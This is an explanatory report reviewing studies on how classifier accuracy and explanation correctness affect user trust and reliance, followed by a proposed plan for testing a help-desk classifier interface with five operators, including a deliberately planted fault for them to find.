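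In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested whether people trust a classifier more when its explanations are true. The 286 participants, recruited online, played the administrator of a company's social media channel for teenagers. Each person judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged the same 15 again with a classifier's label beside each one. Participants were told the second set was "very similar" so that they wouldn't feel bound to repeat their answers.

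The classifier was right about 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets, depending on the group. It highlighted four words that really had driven the label, four random words, or none. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about trust, which gave these averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Classifier's accuracy | True highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
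| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust most, and highlights never raised it. Random highlights lowered trust in the middling classifier, and both kinds of highlights lowered trust in the best one. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) also found that a model's accuracy, whether people read about it or saw it for themselves, generally affected trust more than the model's confidence did.

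People said they trusted the best classifier most when it had no highlights, but they seemed more likely to abandon a correct answer for its wrong one when it showed true highlights. In *Trust in automated decision making*, the thesis behind the paper, Papenmeier (2019) reports that among people whose 15 tweets included a mistake by this classifier, 4 of 14 followed it into error with true highlights, compared with 1 of 23 with no highlights. An exact test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.06, without correcting for the study's many comparisons. Papenmeier also urges caution about such small numbers, so the result is a reason to measure behaviour but doesn't prove that true highlights mislead people.

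Participants seem to have rated a classifier as predictable when it agreed with them. Papenmeier and her colleagues made the worst classifier by training a copy of the best one on reversed labels, so it was just as predictable as the best one. Anyone who understood it could have reversed its labels and been right 97% of the time. But participants rated its predictability at about 2 out of 5, compared with about 3 for the best classifier.

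The experiment does not test false explanations that look sensible. These should worry a help desk most, because people are less likely to notice that they are wrong than when an explanation is made of random words.

### Explanations that persuade people of wrong labels

*Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects* (Löfström, Löfström and Johansson, 2018) asked six people who knew the material, three senior media researchers and three employees of a media company, to judge explanations. The classifier sorted Swedish news articles into Politics and Social Issues with 74% accuracy, and a method that removed one word at a time identified the influential words. Each expert read six articles and wrote down what they thought of the results. The classifier had labelled two articles correctly and two wrongly, all with high confidence. It was unsure about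 the other two, so for those the experts saw the influential words but no label.

| Articles | Expert agreed with the original coding | Expert disagreed | Expert chose neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrongly labelled | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The written answers show how people persuaded themselves to agree with the classifier. One expert associated the title "local government commissioner" with politics, but could see why the classifier had given it less weight, since it came at the end of the article. Löfström and colleagues warn that explanations may persuade readers that a wrong prediction is right.

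The warning is reasonable, but the study can't show how often this happens. Every article came with highlighted words, and we don't know how the experts would have judged them without the highlights. The IssueTAG survey also lacked this comparison. Even the senior researchers, who had worked on the coding rules, contradicted one another, so some of the five disagreements may have arisen because the articles fitted both labels.

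A newer experiment with text includes the missing comparison. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers whether short messages praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning effort instead of ability. Each participant judged 20 messages with each of five displays. GPT-4's labels were right for 16 of the 20. The table gives the tutors' figure first, then the crowd workers'.

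| Display | Wrong answers where GPT-4 was wrong | Wrong answers where GPT-4 was right | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 52% / 54% | 25% / 22% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Label only | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Label and highlights | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Label and written reason | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Label, highlights and reason | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

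The comparison in the first row matters because people who saw no label still misjudged about half of the messages GPT-4 got wrong, presumably because those messages were hard. Seeing the wrong label raised that error rate by 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for crowd workers. Adding written reasons made people follow both right and wrong labels more often, much as in the invented example. Highlights did not significantly change how often people followed either. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both added several seconds per message.

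Other tasks show a similar pattern. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the model was wrong, the odds of a correct answer were less than half as high for raters who saw its judgement with evidence and reasoning as for unaided raters. Seeing the judgement alone did no statistically significant harm. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated job applicants from their CVs with the help of an AI score, which was 40% too low for half the applicants. Explanations kept people's ratings closer to the low scores but had little effect on how they used the accurate ones.

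### How correct an explanation has to be

The experiments so far measured trust or agreement. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured understanding in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, and registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They showed jagged line charts to 200 crowd workers with university degrees. A simulated AI put each chart in class A or class B based on a peak or dip somewhere in it. Random peaks and dips elsewhere looked much the same, so people needed the explanation, a coloured region, to know where to look.

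In four groups, the coloured region covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that mattered. People practised on 20 charts, learning the AI's answer after each, then predicted its answers for 20 more. Random guessing would get about half of those predictions right.

| Correctness of the explanation | Predictions that were right | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
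| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% than at 100%, and going down to 55% made no further meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, only 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 charts right, and many others did no better than chance.

Of those 23 successful people, only 12 could name the rule, while nine described a different pattern and two reported none. An operator who predicts labels well may therefore be unable to say what needs fixing, so the test should ask operators to do both. People's self-ratings were also a poor guide to their understanding. When explanations were 55% correct, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group predicted barely better than chance. Ratings rose with performance only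 when the explanations were fully correct, and even then the link was weak to moderate.

Baer and colleagues chose charts so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew, as they can when they read a message. The results would apply to text only if the classifier used clues that people wouldn't guess from reading the message, such as a signature. Researchers would also need to know the real reason for each label, which they could do by planting a clue.

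Errors in the explanation would also have to do similar damage. A coloured region shifted sideways still covers part of the peak, but highlights that include three of four decisive words and miss "not" can reverse the meaning. Neither 85% nor 70% should therefore be used as a standard for highlighted words. Chen and colleagues ran a similar study with text, but they varied the form of the explanations rather than their correctness. Papenmeier and colleagues did vary correctness with text, but only between true and random words, and they measured trust instead of prediction.

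### Choosing people, topics and duration

Most of this evidence comes from people who do not maintain classifiers. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers were all students. Crowd workers are suitable for testing whether people misread a colour scale, since staff probably misread it in the same way, but they are less suitable for testing how an operator will treat a label she disagrees with.

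The tutors in the experiment by Chen and colleagues followed fewer wrong labels than the crowd workers but also ignored more right ones, so they were slightly less accurate overall (71% against 75%). Expertise may not explain why the tutors followed labels less often. They did no better than the crowd workers when no label was shown, so the task may not have tested their expertise, and they were also 17 years younger on average.

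Researchers can recruit quickly for topics that anyone knows, such as hockey and baseball, but participants can also easily guess a sensible label. With specialist topics, crowd workers can't recognise many of the mistakes, so researchers may blame the interface for problems caused by the workers' lack of knowledge. An organisation testing its own interface should use its own messages and staff.

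A half-hour test is long enough to reveal a confusing display. In the chart experiment, average performance with fully correct explanations rose clearly above chance by the seventh practice chart. But a short test can't show whether operators will still read the explanations months later. They may get better at using them, or they may come to accept odd highlights as they grow familiar with them, as people in the textbook experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues apparently did. Mistakes are also much rarer in daily work than in most tests, so operators have less reason to look for them. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time.

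### A test for five operators

A help desk with five operators can't split them into groups large enough to compare, so each person should work both with and without explanations. The following plan combines methods from the studies above, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It takes about two hours per person, plus some preparation by a developer.

1. **Prepare the messages.** Collect 40 messages that the classifier labelled correctly and 40 that it got wrong. Two colleagues who won't take the test label them independently, and the team replaces any on which they disagree. Divide the messages into two sets of similar difficulty, each with 20 right and 20 wrong labels.
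2. **Plant a fault.** The developer adds an invented sign-off, "Kind regards, Marta", to many refund messages and trains a separate copy of the classifier on them. Adding the sign-off to login messages should now change their label to Refund. With an LLM classifier, the developer can put a misleading example in a copy of the prompt.
3. **Judge labels.** For each message, the operator chooses a topic, sees the label, and gives a final answer. She works through one set with explanations and the other without. The order and the choice of set vary between operators. Record the time as well.
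4. **Predict labels.** Using the faulty copy, she practises on a few messages with explanations, then predicts the labels of 20 new ones before and after seeing an explanation. The classifier should give about half of them a surprising label. Hide the label itself, and leave out written reasons that name it.
5. **Find and repair the fault.** Tell her only that too many messages are going to Refund, and give her 20 minutes. Then run the repaired classifier on messages she hasn't seen, and count the labels she has fixed and broken.
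6. **Ask for her opinion last**, so that her ratings don't influence her answers.

The questions can be in everyday language:

| Question | What a good answer looks like |
|---|---|
| Where will the classifier send "I can't log in. Kind regards, Marta"? | Refund, even though Login is correct |
| What will happen if we delete the last line? | The label will change to Login |
| "Card" is highlighted here. Does it always point to Payment? | We can't tell from one message |
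| What would you change, and which other messages might move? | The sign-off in the training messages, and a check of other messages signed by Marta |
| What would make you reject this label? | Something specific in the message or the explanation |

The team should agree on grounds for failing the interface before anyone takes the test. Reasonable ones would be:

- With explanations, operators accept at least 10 more of the 100 wrong labels than without them.
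- They predict the surprising labels no better after seeing the explanations.
- Fewer than three of the five find the planted sign-off.
- At least two operators' repairs break more labels than they fix, and the interface gives no warning.

The invented interface at the start of this section would fail on the first ground because acceptance of wrong labels rose from 60 to 77 out of 100. These limits are a matter of judgement, and a team that removes people's posts might set stricter ones.

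A test with five people can reveal a serious fault but can't confirm a small improvement. Even if all 100 judgements per condition were independent, a 17-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The real margin is probably wider, because each operator judges many messages and several operators judge the same one. The team should also look at each person's results. If four operators improve and the fifth accepts almost everything, the fifth may need a different display or more training.

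An interface that passes the test still needs to be checked in daily use. The software could add two known wrong labels a week to each operator's queue, which would give another 100 judgements in ten weeks. Operators should know about the wrong labels but not which messages have them, and the software must correct any they miss before a customer is affected. If operators catch far fewer mistakes than they did in the test, they may have stopped reading the explanations, and giving them fewer messages to check might help more than redesigning the display.
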